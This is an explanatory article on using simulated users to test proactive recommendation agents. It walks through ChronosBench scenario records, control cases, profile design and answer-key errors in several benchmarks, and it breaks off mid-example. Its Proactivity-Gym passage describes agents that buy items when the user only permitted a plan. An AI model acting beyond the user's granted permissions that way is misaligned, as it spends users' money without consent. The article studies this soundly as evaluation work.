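# Simulated users for testing proactive recommendation agents: profiles, rejection reasons and changes of intention

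## What a simulated user is and why proactive agents are tested with one

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person when developers test an interactive system. It opens the conversation, reads the replies, and accepts or rejects offers, so developers can run hundreds of conversations without recruiting anyone. In most current work, the program is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with written instructions about whom to play. Developers of recommender systems (software that suggests products, films, flights or jobs) have used simulated users for years. They now use them to test agents that contact customers unasked, for example to report that the price of a camera set has dropped below a customer's limit.

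*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. A proactive agent is an AI system that starts helpful actions or messages without a request at that moment, though the user may well have asked earlier without getting a result. Such agents became consumer products in autumn 2026. OpenAI's Dots, which can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps, compete with Meta's Muse, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

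A classical recommender returns a ranked list when a user visits. A recommendation agent can take more kinds of action, such as asking a question, searching a catalogue or putting something in a cart. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as one that repeatedly observes the user and the output of its tools, works out goals and constraints, acts, and updates its memory.

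A user simulator is a program that plays the user. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the usual form, which takes a profile (a structured description of the user) and a recommended item and returns a reply in ordinary language. A scripted user is a simulated user whose goals, constraints and changes of mind somebody wrote down before the test. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes one such script. It has the simulator play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves the most money. Davis is also in debt, sad and very brief. The agent under test has no access to this script.

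### Fixed logs and interactive tests

The alternative to a simulated user is a fixed log, a record of past conversations or activity. The developer shows the system the record up to some point, asks for its next move, and compares that move with what came next or with an annotator's label. Logs are useful because they can come from actual people and can be large. According to the summary in *ProactBench* (2026), ProAgentBench holds more than 28,000 session events on when to step in while someone is using a computer and what to offer.

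A log of past behaviour cannot show how a user would have reacted to something the system did not do. Suppose a log shows that a shopper bought a washing machine on 28 August, after a discount. If an agent had written to the shopper on the 20th about a different model, the shopper might have been interested or annoyed, or might have set a new price limit. The log does not contain that reaction, and its entries after the 20th show only what the shopper did without the message.

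Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, conclude that proactive agents "may only be faithfully evaluated through interaction", because the assistant's behaviour shapes what the user does next. They fault an earlier system, ContextAgent, for relying on static samples. The "only" is arguable, since logs can still be used to test narrower abilities, such as whether an agent recognises the moments when people tend to want help. But the premise is supported by a study in which Oh and colleagues showed 30 participants written scenarios about assistants. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of cases when it competed with work already under way, but in 97.8% of cases when the agent prepared it during inactive hours, even though that help needed corrections the next morning. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent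 that had respected the user's wishes overstepped them, and rose by only 1.27 after the reverse change. The participants were judging accounts of somebody else's week, so the effects may differ in size for people with their own assistants. Still, the results indicate that people's response to an offer depends on when it comes and on what the agent did before.

The choice of test can also change how well a system appears to perform. *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation* (2023) first scored ChatGPT as a recommender on fixed conversations and got unsatisfactory results, which it attributes to a protocol that rewards a system for matching the recorded item from the conversation so far. When language models played the users, ChatGPT did better than the leading specialised systems of the time, and those systems improved too. These results alone don't show which test is closer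 to real customers. An interactive test replaces recorded reactions with invented ones. In *UserSimCRS v2*, a toolkit for testing recommenders, Bernard and Balog (2025) therefore treat simulation as a way to preselect systems before people try them.

### Three kinds of proactivity

Tests of proactive agents cover three rather different jobs, and the simulated user has different work to do in each.

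Following up on an unmet request is the job closest to shopping. The user asked for something, nothing suitable was available, and the agent has to watch the market and come back when that changes. The agent already knows what the user needs, but it must judge whether a change in the market meets that need. The simulated user must keep the same conditions from the original request to the follow-up.

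A proactive agent offers help based on the activity it observes, without waiting for a request. In an example from Nathani and colleagues, an assistant sees a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's text saying they are out of soap, and adds soap to the list. In their benchmark of 143 tasks, a simulated user moves through a simulated phone screen by screen while the assistant watches. The assistant may propose a plan, which the user accepts or rejects, but at most steps it should propose nothing.

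An agent can prepare work between sessions without the user seeing it. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has just scheduled a project review, infers that the user will soon want review materials, and assembles them in idle time. It then decides whether to send them at once, hold them for a later reply or store them silently. The paper's simulated user works through an ordered list of needs and skips any that the agent has already covered, so successful anticipation shortens the conversation. Conversations averaged 6.91 turns, compared with 8.11 for an agent that only reacts. In a fixed log, the user would still ask about needs the agent had already covered, so the log would not show the saved turns. Scheduling is also difficult. In multi-day simulations by Oh and colleagues, with the models' reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 scored 51.7% on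 putting urgent work first and deferring what competed with it, while every other model scored below 20%.

### From agendas to language models

Simulated users are older than language models of this kind. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, wanted to train the part of a spoken tourist-information system that decides what to reply (a POMDP is the underlying mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty). Training required about ten thousand dialogues, which nobody could collect without a working system.

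Their simulated user has a state *S* = (*A*, *G*), where *A* is an agenda and *G* is a goal. The goal is a pair *G* = (*C*, *R*), where *C* is a set of constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and *R* is a set of requests, such as the bar's name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack of things still to say. It starts with one statement per constraint, then one question per request, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the simulator removes the top *n* items from the stack and says them, where *n* is a random number, usually small. The system's replies push new items onto the stack. In the worked example, the system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator adds "cheap" to the stack and puts a correction on top of it, so the user first insists on beer and mentions the price a turn later.

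Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's parameters by hand, trained the system on simulated dialogues and tested it with 40 people. It found a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6%), although the speech recogniser got nearly three in ten words wrong. This is evidence that a system trained on the simulator works for people, but the experiment did not measure whether the simulator talks like people. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), Balog and Zhai note that the literature often mislabels the simulation method as "rule-based", although it is a probabilistic framework.

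Zhang and Balog applied the agenda to recommenders in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020). A simpler test, which uses a hidden target item, was spreading in the same field. In *Seamlessly Unifying Attributes and Items* (2020), which follows earlier work by Lei and colleagues and by Sun and Zhang, the tester takes a record of one user choosing one item and makes that item the hidden target. The simulated user responds positively only to that item and its attributes, and leaves when the turns run out. *Rethinking Conversational Recommendations* (2022) objects that all users with the same target then respond in the same way, whereas real people do not value every attribute of an item they like. It therefore gives each user a separate set of preferred attributes, though it draws those sets at random.

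Papers still use the hidden-target design despite the criticism. *Research on Conversational Recommender System Considering Consumer Types* (2025) does so while acknowledging that the simulator cannot fully capture memory or long-term shifts in preference. In *Re2A* (2026), a language model plays the user, keeps the target private for up to 20 system turns, and accepts only the matching item. For testing follow-up agents, the design has a more basic weakness that these papers did not need to consider. A hidden-target user accepts or refuses an item for what it is, so the design has no natural way to represent a customer who refuses a product in April and wants the same product nine days later because it is cheaper.

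Language models were already simulating users for recommenders when τ-bench appeared in June 2024. Yao and colleagues applied the idea to agents that look up and change records in a shop's or an airline's database. GPT-4 improvises the user's wording from the hidden script, which is specific enough that only one final state of the database is correct. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), users in the later UserBench reveal their preferences gradually, and τ²-bench lets the simulated user operate tools as well. Some simulators still use an agenda. Bernard and Balog use one to decide what the user will do and add a language model for the phrasing, and the subtitle of *ARGUS* (2026) includes the words "agenda-driven framework".

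### ChronosBench

In τ-bench, the user speaks first and the conversation ends in one sitting. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ChronosBench, a benchmark whose tasks extend over calendar time. The team comes from the University of Science and Technology of China and Meituan, a Chinese online-services company best known for food delivery. ChronosBench has 1,052 training cases on product recommendation, job search and flight booking, and 216 test cases on buying a car, finding a house and booking tickets.

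A run has three parties. GPT-4.1 plays the user from a script. The agent under test answers in a fixed format, with a message for the user, one action, and its current record of the task. The environment supplies the facts outside the conversation, such as products and prices on a given date, and these facts are the environment state. It is no working market, just a few dated snapshots that a language model wrote in advance. In the paper's notation a reactive agent computes its response from the dialogue history, the user's query and the environment state:

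$$R_t = f(H_t, Q_t, E_t)$$

In the proactive case, the user has sent no query, but the environment has changed from $E_t$ to $E_{t+\Delta}$. The agent must then either write to the user or stay silent.

In one sample dialogue, dated 13 April, a user asks for a wireless security camera set with easy installation and good night vision. The agent looks up what is on sale and presents three sets, at 420, 350 and 160 dollars. The user rejects all three and only then says that the set must cost less than 300 dollars and include at least 30 days of cloud storage. The agent sets a reminder with those conditions, and the user agrees to wait.

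The dormant period that follows represents nine days but takes no time to run in the test. A monitoring program sends the agent the snapshot for 22 April in place of a user message. The 420-dollar set now costs 295 dollars and includes a year of cloud storage. The agent sends a follow-up, a message it initiates after the environment state has changed. In a simple case, the user would accept and the agent would close the task. This is a complex case, so the user asks for two more features and raises the limit to 400 dollars. The agent sets a second reminder and returns on 6 May with a set at 399 dollars. Every scenario also has a negative branch, in which the last snapshot contains nothing suitable and the agent should not message the user.

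The loop tests what the agent offers more thoroughly than when it makes the offer. Shi and colleagues assume that the monitor reports at a fixed frequency and that the user responds immediately to the first follow-up. Their setup does not penalize the agent for sending a message in the middle of a working day, whereas Oh and colleagues simulate users whose feedback can alter later interactions.

At each turn the agent picks exactly one of seven actions:

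| Action | Name in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Look up what is currently available | INFO_RETRIEVAL |
| Set a reminder with the conditions to watch for | SET_REMINDER |
| Contact the user about a suitable new offer | FOLLOW_UP |
| Say nothing, because the new state still does not fit | KEEP_SILENT |
| Close the task once the user has confirmed that the need is met | COMPLETE_TASK |
| Flag the task for a human after the user refuses or is dissatisfied | FAILED_TASK |
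| Just reply, as an ordinary assistant would | NO_ACTION |

The agent's prompt mentions FAILED_TASK in its instructions, but its response format permits only the other six values.

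## Writing the scenario: an obstacle, a later change and a control case

A ChronosBench scenario is a data record that a person or a model fills in before the run begins. It describes who the user is, what she asks for, why the first offers fail, what is on sale at later dates and how her needs change. The obstacle is essential because a user who finds a suitable product at once gives the agent nothing to follow up on. The later change tests whether the agent updates its conditions. The control case, or negative branch, tests whether the agent can stay silent.

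### The fields of the record

Shi and colleagues print one complete record, about a washing machine. Its profile describes a young professional in a small apartment, with little space for laundry and a strict budget after moving house. She values reliability, energy efficiency and basic after-sales support. In her initial query, she asks for a compact, reliable and energy-efficient machine but doesn't mention a price.

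The initial environment state, for 15 August 2025, lists four machines with their prices, dimensions, energy ratings, warranties and level of support. It also includes the weekday and the weather, which are irrelevant to the purchase.

The rejection reason contains the obstacle. The user can pay at most 2,500 yuan and wants an energy rating of A or better and a warranty of at least two years. One machine, the TinyWash, is within budget but meets neither the rating nor the warranty requirement.

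The scenario then has two alternative states for 28 August. In the positive branch, the CompactClean has dropped from 2,900 to 2,450 yuan and now has a two-year warranty. In the negative branch, it is no longer on the list and no other machine qualifies. A simple case ends with these two states.

A complex case has three more fields. The first is the intention shift, which the user states only after the agent's first suitable follow-up. In this case, her company has reimbursed her, so she can now pay 3,000 yuan, and she would like a quick-wash programme for busy mornings. The other two fields are a positive state for 10 September and a negative one for 12 September.

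The table shows which machines pass. The first three columns use the original conditions. The last two use the changed conditions, assuming she still wants the two-year warranty.

| Machine | 15 Aug, initial | 28 Aug, positive | 28 Aug, negative | 10 Sept, positive | 12 Sept, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraWash Mini | No: 3,200 yuan | No: 3,150 yuan | No: 3,150 yuan | **Yes**: 2,990 yuan, quick-wash | No: 3,150 yuan, no quick-wash |
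| CompactClean | No: 2,900 yuan, one-year warranty | **Yes**: 2,450 yuan, two-year warranty | Absent | **Yes**: 2,450 yuan, quick-wash | No: no quick-wash |
| EcoSpin | No: 3,500 yuan | Absent | No: 3,400 yuan | No: 3,250 yuan | Absent |
| TinyWash | No: rating B, one-year warranty | No: rating B, one-year warranty | No: rating B, one-year warranty | Absent | No: rating B, one-year warranty |

### How GPT-4.1 filled the record

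GPT-4.1 generates each of these records from a prompt. A program fills in the prompt with random entries from a template file for the domain, such as a product type, a quality level and a suggested rejection reason. The prompt specifies a user whom some constraint blocks at first, and initial options that all fall short in some way. The positive update must contain at least one suitable option. The negative update should resemble the initial state, with some changes, but every option in it must still fail. The prompt also encourages rejection reasons other than price.

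The instruction to include only product information in the product list is worth copying. A comment such as "exceeds the user's budget" would give the agent the judgement that the test is supposed to measure.

The 1,052 training cases include 338 on product recommendation, 383 on job search and 331 on flight booking; 791 are simple and 261 complex. The 216 test cases are split equally among three other domains. Each domain has 27 simple and 9 complex scenarios, and each scenario counts as two cases, one per branch. Each branch therefore has only 27 complex test cases, so one case changes its score on complex cases by 3.7 percentage points.

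Shi and colleagues filtered out some unqualified samples afterwards, and GPT-4.1 graded the training dialogues turn by turn. But a dialogue can read well and still be based on a faulty record. The washing machine belongs to a training domain, so a fault in its record affects what a model learns rather than its test score.

### What an author has to check

Two careful readers should be able to fill in the table above and get the same result, but with this record they might not. The user has limited space, but the record gives no measurements. The UltraWash Mini is one centimetre wider, two deeper and two taller than the CompactClean, so a 59-centimetre gap would rule it out on 10 September. A simulated user could accept the UltraWash Mini in one run and refuse it in the next without contradicting the record. The user also asks for reliability, but no snapshot includes any information about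 it.

The CompactClean's warranty doubles to two years between 15 and 28 August, and the price cut alone would not have made the machine suitable. The generation prompt allows small changes to products that reappear, and a seller might well extend a warranty during a sale. But the snapshot marks the discount and not the longer warranty, so an agent that updates only the prices in its notes would wrongly fail to recommend the machine. That is a fair test if it is intentional. If the scenario is supposed to be about a price drop, the warranty should have been two years from the start.

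The missing quick-wash information is more serious. None of the first three snapshots mentions the feature. When the agent offers the CompactClean on 28 August, the user replies that she wants quick-wash and can pay more. The machine meets all her other conditions, so the obvious next step is to check whether it has quick-wash. Shi and colleagues instead assume that the first update cannot satisfy her changed needs, and an agent that never sets a second reminder fails the case. Yet on 10 September the same machine, at the same price, has quick-wash. Adding "no quick-wash" to the August snapshot and letting a different machine qualify in September would remove the ambiguity.

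When the user changes her mind, she says that her space and energy requirements remain the same and doesn't mention the warranty. The omission is harmless here because the only machine with a short warranty in September also has a B rating, but in another record it could determine the result.

The record also may not test the change of mind at all. Suppose an agent sets its second reminder with the old conditions (2,500 yuan, rating A, two-year warranty). On 10 September it finds the CompactClean at 2,450 yuan and writes to the user, who is pleased because the machine happens to have quick-wash. On 12 September nothing meets the old conditions, so the agent stays silent. It behaves correctly in both branches even though it has ignored everything the user said about her new needs.

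The security-camera dialogue is better in this respect, because the only suitable set at the end costs $399. An agent still using the old $300 limit would miss it.

An author can detect such problems by comparing every snapshot with both sets of conditions:

| Snapshot | Products that meet the original conditions | Products that meet the changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Needed: none. Found: none | Not relevant |
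| First update, positive | Needed: at least one. Found: CompactClean | Needed: none. Found: unclear, because quick-wash is missing |
| First update, negative | Needed: none. Found: none | Not relevant |
| Second update, positive | Needed: none. Found: CompactClean | Needed: at least one. Found: UltraWash Mini, CompactClean |
| Second update, negative | Needed: at least one. Found: none | Needed: none. Found: none |

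ChronosBench's rules do not include the two requirements for the second update under the original conditions. Those requirements make an agent fail if it has not followed the change. Two edits to the washing-machine record would satisfy them. The first is to remove the CompactClean from the 10 September list, leaving only the UltraWash Mini at 2,990 yuan, which an agent still using the old limit would ignore. The second is to lower the CompactClean's price on 12 September from 2,700 to 2,450 yuan, still without quick-wash, which would cause the same agent to send an unwanted message.

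*TurnFlow* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, runs automatic checks specific to each type of scenario, and only scenarios that pass go on to simulation. For example, if the user's goal is meant to shift, the scenario must contain an unresolved strategic decision, followed by practical requests whose validity depends on resolving it. ChronosBench would be harder to check automatically because each snapshot describes its products in a single passage of prose, and the user's conditions are prose too. If the prices, ratings and limits are also stored as separate values, a program can fill in the table for every record.

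### Why a test needs cases where silence is right

Every run in the positive branch ends with a suitable product, so an agent that forwarded every update to its user would do well there without judging any of them, but it would fail in the negative branch. ChronosBench weights the two branches equally, so an agent that always messages the user, or never does, can score at most 50% overall.

Real models tend to interrupt. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses by ten models to events in simulated email, calendar and other apps. They rejected 3,575 responses, 61.2% of which came too early or went too far. Qwen3.8-27B was never inactive when the annotators thought help was due, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only whether an agent steps in. But it held back in just 0.38% of its responses, and the annotators accepted only 55.1%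 of its responses overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash held back in 30.1% and had 72.9% accepted, the best result of the ten. The situations were constructed and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds, so the exact shares may not carry over to other users.

An earlier study, *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It classified Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on proactive phone tasks and found that 60% were unwarranted interventions and 20% were cases where the model wrongly did nothing.

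Scoring a scenario and its control as a pair can make the test stricter. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task in which the agent should act and one in which it should not, and its primary measure is accuracy over pairs. If an agent earns credit only when it gets both tasks right, an agent that always acts scores zero instead of 50%.

A control case is most informative when it differs from the positive case in one relevant detail. *ProAct* (2026), which tests a humanoid robot, derives its ten "negative traps" from positive cases by changing the context as little as possible, so a system that reacts to the surface cue fails. In one trap, the user stands up to fetch water rather than to leave. In another, someone describes a sad film scene but is not personally distressed.

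The scenarios in ChronosBench vary in difficulty. The example in its generation prompt is demanding because the designer will consider a monitor once it costs less than 3,800 yuan, and the negative state prices it at 3,900. A flight-booking dialogue is also demanding. The user needs two business-class seats from Tokyo to Shenzhen around midday, for at most 1,200 dollars each. One flight leaves at noon but costs 1,320 dollars, another costs 1,120 but leaves at 07:30, and a third goes to Guangzhou. The washing-machine record is much easier on 28 August, because it drops the CompactClean and the cheapest machine with an acceptable rating and warranty is 650 yuan over the limit. Keeping the CompactClean in the list at 2,450 yuan, with its old one-year warranty, would test whether the agent checks anything besides the price.

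The monitor example has a subtler weakness. In the negative state, a second 4K monitor falls to 3,500 yuan, well below the user's limit. It is unsuitable because the designer needs high colour accuracy and an adjustable stand, but these needs appear only in the profile, which the agent cannot see. The agent can be sure it should stay silent only if the simulated user has mentioned them or made clear that no other model will do. An author should therefore base the correct answer on what the user will have told the agent by then.

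An author can also keep the event constant and vary the user. Chen and colleagues run every proactive task with four users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. When the user arrives at the office in the morning, the right action may be to order coffee, ask first or do nothing, depending on the user's routine, which the agent has to infer from activity logs. For the washing machine, an author could reuse the positive state of 28 August with a second user who insists on a three-year warranty.

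An agent should sometimes stay silent even when a perfect offer appears. Oh and colleagues include cases where the opportunity has lapsed or the user's problem has already gone away. For example, a shopper who bought a machine elsewhere on 20 August does not need a message about a discount on the 28th. In ChronosBench, silence is right only when an update contains no suitable product, so an agent that never checks whether the need still exists can pass every negative branch. For a test of this to be fair, the agent must be able to find out that the need has gone, such as from a receipt in an inbox it can read.

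The number of updates matters too. In a simple negative case, the agent sees one unsuitable snapshot, and the run ends when it stays silent. In a complex case, the first update is always suitable, even in the negative branch, and silence becomes the right answer only at the second. The negative state for 28 August is therefore not used when the washing-machine record runs as a complex case. An actual price monitor might report dozens of unsuitable changes before a good one, and an agent that wrongly interrupts after one update in ten would annoy its user long before then. HALO comes closer to this, with 400 scenarios of four to six events each. The researchers can stop after any event and ask the agent what to do, which gives 2,160 decision points, including some where help would be premature and some where it would come too late. But each decision starts afresh, so an earlier interruption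 doesn't affect the user's later mood.

### Running the scenario before using it

Some faults only show up when a program runs the scenario. Nathani and colleagues built this into PARE, their simulated phone environment. A coding agent based on Claude receives the environment's code, which it cannot alter, and a selection of apps that the scenario must use. It then works in four stages:

1. It describes the scenario in ordinary language, and a language model compares the description with existing ones to rule out duplicates.
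2. It writes code that fills the apps with data, such as contacts, emails and saved apartments.
3. It writes the sequence of events, together with the correct actions for both the user and the assistant.
4. It writes the conditions that decide whether a run has succeeded.

After each of the last three stages, the system runs the scenario with only the scripted events and the correct actions, and no language model plays the user or the assistant. The paper calls this oracle mode. If the run fails, the coding agent gets the error and tries again. The researchers then read each candidate to check that the story makes sense, the success conditions are correct and the events are realistic. This process produced the benchmark's 143 scenarios.

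In one scenario, an email sets a monthly budget for the user's apartment search. The correct actions are to look up the saved apartments, propose removing those over the budget, wait for approval and then remove them. If an apartment has no price or the assistant has no way to remove it, a run of the correct actions fails, and the scenario's writer finds the problem before any model loses points for it.

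This shows that at least one route leads to success, but not that wrong routes fail, since a success condition that accepted everything would also pass. A scenario author can check this by running deliberately bad agents. In the washing-machine scenario, one agent would write after every update, a second would never write, and a third would keep using the old conditions after the user has changed them. The first should fail the negative branch and the second should fail the positive one. The third should fail at least one branch, but with the current record it would pass both.

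A successful run also doesn't show that the answer key is correct. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-bench in which the user cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of any others. The two remaining bookings cost $402 and $306, for a total of $708, but the answer key requires $1,628 because it also counts the reservations the user wanted to cancel. An agent failed the task even though it took all five expected actions, left the database in the right state and gave a sensible answer, while a scripted run that used the same wrong total as the key would have passed.

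People find many such errors after the automatic checks. Pei and colleagues started with 568 candidate scenarios. A program that checked structure and execution passed 509, and a language model that reviewed their logic and timing passed 400 of those. Two human reviewers then read each of the 400, with a third to settle split votes, and sent 111 back for revision. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents on emotional users, replayed a correct run for each task and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, finding 101 that needed correction. For selected tasks that every tested model had failed in every trial, a person took the agent's place with the same kind of tools and completed them.

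## Writing the profile: which details change behaviour

A profile can contain a lot of biography without affecting what the simulated user does. In ChronosBench, the washing-machine buyer's limits are in the rejection reason, and none of them depends on her age or job. Her profile briefly describes her circumstances and motive, mainly to give the language model material for the conversation. A profile can still affect a decision by accident, as with the monitor buyer's unstated need for accurate colours.

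A simulated user's profile may affect only how she words her messages. Depending on the system, it can also determine which offers she accepts, how much she reveals, how long she tolerates unsuitable offers, and what the agent may do without asking her.

### Decisions and wording

*RecUserSim* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects more clearly than most. Its simulated users talk to a restaurant recommender, and each has a profile covering basic information, environment, preferences and behaviour traits. The model playing the user rates each reply, chooses one or more of five actions, and then writes a message. Tastes and habits affect the first two steps. For example, a restaurant that moderately suits the user may start with three points and gain a fourth if it is new and the user likes novelty. After a good recommendation, a casual user may end the conversation,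 while an indecisive one may ask for more details.

After the message is written, separate tools adjust its length, formality and "information richness". Changes to length and formality affect only the wording, and they come after the user's decision, so they cannot turn an acceptance into a refusal. Information richness can affect the content, because the tool may allow a user with a low setting only two key points in a message, such as a time and a place. Cutting a key point can withhold a condition that the agent needs to set a reminder. An author who tests follow-up agents should therefore treat information richness as one of the settings that control what the user discloses.

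Huawei used the simulator while developing its Celia Food Assistant, and six people also rated 100 conversations from each of two versions. Their average score for the assistant's choice of action rose from 2.16 for the demo to 3.81 for the online version. The simulated users' average rose from 3.37 to 3.84 with GPT-4o mini, and from 3.30 to 3.96 with GPT-4o. The simulated users also preferred the online version but, despite their detailed profiles, were far too lenient with the demo.

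### Traits, decision styles and permissions

Personality traits are a popular way to describe a user, but they are only loosely related to any particular decision. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) creates 32 users from different combinations of the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. GPT-4o adds an age, background, interests, lifestyle, daily plans and long-term goals. Each user spends 14 simulated days at home, following a routine that a language model plans each morning. Every 2.5 simulated minutes, an assistant sees what the user is doing and decides whether to suggest something.

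A low score for extraversion doesn't determine whether somebody wants a book recommendation with her coffee. GPT-4o therefore turns each profile into a personal marking scheme, which Gemini 2.0 Flash applies through four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the content suit the user's preferences?
- Is the assistant making suggestions at the right frequency?
- Is this a good moment?
- Is the message clear, appropriate in tone and careful with privacy?

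Each yes earns a point. In one example, a user enjoying an espresso gets a book recommendation that meets three criteria but exceeds her preferred frequency, so it scores three out of four. The assistant can also earn points by making no suggestion.

At the end of each day, the assistant trains on these ratings. Over the simulation, its average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3, and it cut its suggestions from 24 an hour to about six. The profiles stayed the same throughout, so the higher ratings reflect a change in the assistant. But the same simulated user supplied both the training signal and the final score, so the assistant learned how that user rates suggestions, and real people might still find one every ten minutes exhausting. Three graduate students judged 90.54% of the ratings they checked to be reasonable, which gives the ratings some support.

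On the last day, average scores ranged from 2.53 for the hardest user to 3.82 for the easiest. The easiest liked philosophical prompts and writing ideas, usually in the late morning or early evening. The hardest wanted material for debates between 6 and 9 a.m. and introspective suggestions after 9 p.m. Someone writing a profile could state such preferences about content and timing directly. The label "introverted" becomes useful once the profile also states how it affects the user's response to an offer, for example that the user ignores suggestions for group activities.

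Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, skip most of the biography. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, gives the user one of five decision-making styles from a framework by Scott and Bruce and translates each style into numbers:

| Style | Conditions revealed per answer | Volunteers another | Withholds an answer | Patience | Explains a rejection | Reconsiders when asked |
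|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 10% | 0% | × 1.0 | 30% | 20% |
| Dependent | 2 | 35% | 0% | × 1.2 | 60% | 80% |
| Avoidant | 1 | 0% | 50% | × 0.8 | 10% | 10% |
| Intuitive | 1 | 20% | 10% | × 0.9 | 30% | 50% |
| Spontaneous | 1 | 30% | 5% | × 0.7 | 40% | 60% |

The percentages are probabilities. "Reconsiders when asked" is the chance that the user changes their mind when asked about a relevant topic. Patience multiplies a budget that questions and rejected offers use up. A seventh setting, not in the table, controls when other changes of mind can occur.

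Ordinary code applies these numbers, so the language model cannot make an avoidant user more forthcoming. Every style starts from the same request and the same hidden conditions, so an agent's results can be compared across users. A lower score with avoidant users could still come from withheld answers, shorter patience or both, and changing one number at a time would show which. Zhang and colleagues present the settings as stress tests and make no claim about how common each style is among real users.

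A third kind of profile determines what the agent may do alone. Each scenario in Proactivity-Gym, Oh and colleagues' test environment, has three versions of the user: a Reviewer, a Planner and an Operator. In a shopping scenario, the user, Jordan, asks whether a monitor really costs £150, and the agent should notice that Jordan also needs a £10 cable. The Reviewer must approve saving a purchase plan and placing the order. The Planner lets the agent save the plan but must approve the purchase. The Operator lets the agent spend the £160 on both items. All three must approve any later refund claim.

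The monitor, the price and Jordan's needs are the same in all three versions, but buying the monitor is helpful in one and oversteps in the other two. Across 23 combinations of model and agent software, the quality of the work varied little between the three profiles. The agents' choice of how far to go varied more, and was right more often for users who wanted to review the work than for those who delegated it. In 77.21% of the tasks where the agent should have acted alone, it made no valid attempt. A test with only cautious users would have missed this. For an agent that tracks prices, the equivalent detail is whether it may buy the product after a price drop or should only send a message.

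### Profiles from customer data

Profiles can also come from records of what customers did. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) does this for online shops on Shopify. It groups past visits into five clusters by features such as length, searches, product views and purchases. Each simulated shopper gets a two-sentence intent, for example that she is looking for running shoes and is ready to buy. In each cluster, the share of simulated shoppers who are ready to buy follows the rate at which real visitors put something in the cart.

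The shopper also gets a profile with five dimensions: price sensitivity, thoroughness, and interest in luxury, performance and ethics. Price sensitivity is calculated from the gap between the highest price a customer looked at and the average price she paid. A gap of more than 50% indicates a budget buyer and a gap of less than 30% indicates a premium buyer, with adjustments for the product category.

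To find out whether the profiles matter, the researchers took 20 shops that had changed their theme, meaning the design and layout of the site. They ran 600 simulated shoppers per shop and compared the change in the add-to-cart rate with the change among real customers. They repeated this with generic profiles, which pool data from ten busy shops of a similar kind, and with no profile at all. The table gives averages over two runs:

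| What the simulated shopper receives | Shops where the change went in the same direction as for customers | Correlation with the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and shop-specific profile | 69% | 0.64 |
| Intent and generic profile | 62% | 0.27 |
| Intent only | 52% | 0.27 |

The main evidence for shop-specific profiles is in the last column. With 20 shops, the difference between 69% and 62% is between one and two shops, and the best run with each kind of profile got the direction right for 15. Guessing by coin toss would get 14 or more of the 20 right about 6% of the time.

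Castelo and colleagues compare their simulated shoppers with real data from before and after each change. They describe the result as predicting A/B tests, but a true A/B test assigns visitors at random to two versions over the same period. The researchers excluded shops with promotions, seasonal effects or price changes and checked this filtering statistically, which reduces but does not remove the risk of a false comparison. They also chose only shops where the add-to-cart rate had measurably changed, so the test cannot show whether simulated shoppers overreact to redesigns that have no effect on real ones.

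Profiles also helped partly because they made agents more likely to finish their shopping. Without a profile, 17.03% of agents ran out of steps, compared with 9.59% of those with a shop-specific profile. Removing the agents' memory of the current visit worsened the results about as much as removing the profile, with the match in direction falling to 55% and the correlation to 0.29. Prices stayed constant, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the price-sensitivity setting would produce realistic reactions to a discount.

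Using ready-made profiles takes less work. *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) selects 50 synthetic profiles for each application from a public collection, choosing those closest to the application's description. Ratings varied considerably between groups of simulated users for chatbots on beauty, medicine and films, and less for a finance chatbot and a web shop. Nail professionals gave the beauty chatbot low ratings because they often needed professional supplies, while people looking for practical everyday care were happier with its catalogue. Such differences can reveal which customers a system serves badly, though nobody has yet calibrated the ratings against real users. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of personality or patience, because the nail professionals had a different task from the people looking for everyday care.

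### Swapping the profile in a fixed scenario

An author can find out which details matter by running one scenario with several profiles and comparing which offers the user accepts, how many conditions she reveals, and how many unsuitable offers she tolerates. The first runs should use a fixed sequence of agent messages, because a real agent might ask a formal user different questions, and the results would then mix the user's behaviour with the agent's.

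The following example and its figures are invented. A user wants a folding bicycle that costs at most 600 euros, weighs at most 12 kilograms and has mudguards. The author writes three profiles:

- **Ana** is a 34-year-old nurse who writes casually. She reveals one condition per question and leaves after three unsuitable offers.
- **Karl** is a 67-year-old retired teacher who writes formally. He follows the same rules as Ana.
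- **Impatient Ana** has Ana's biography and style, but she reveals everything at the first question and leaves after one unsuitable offer.

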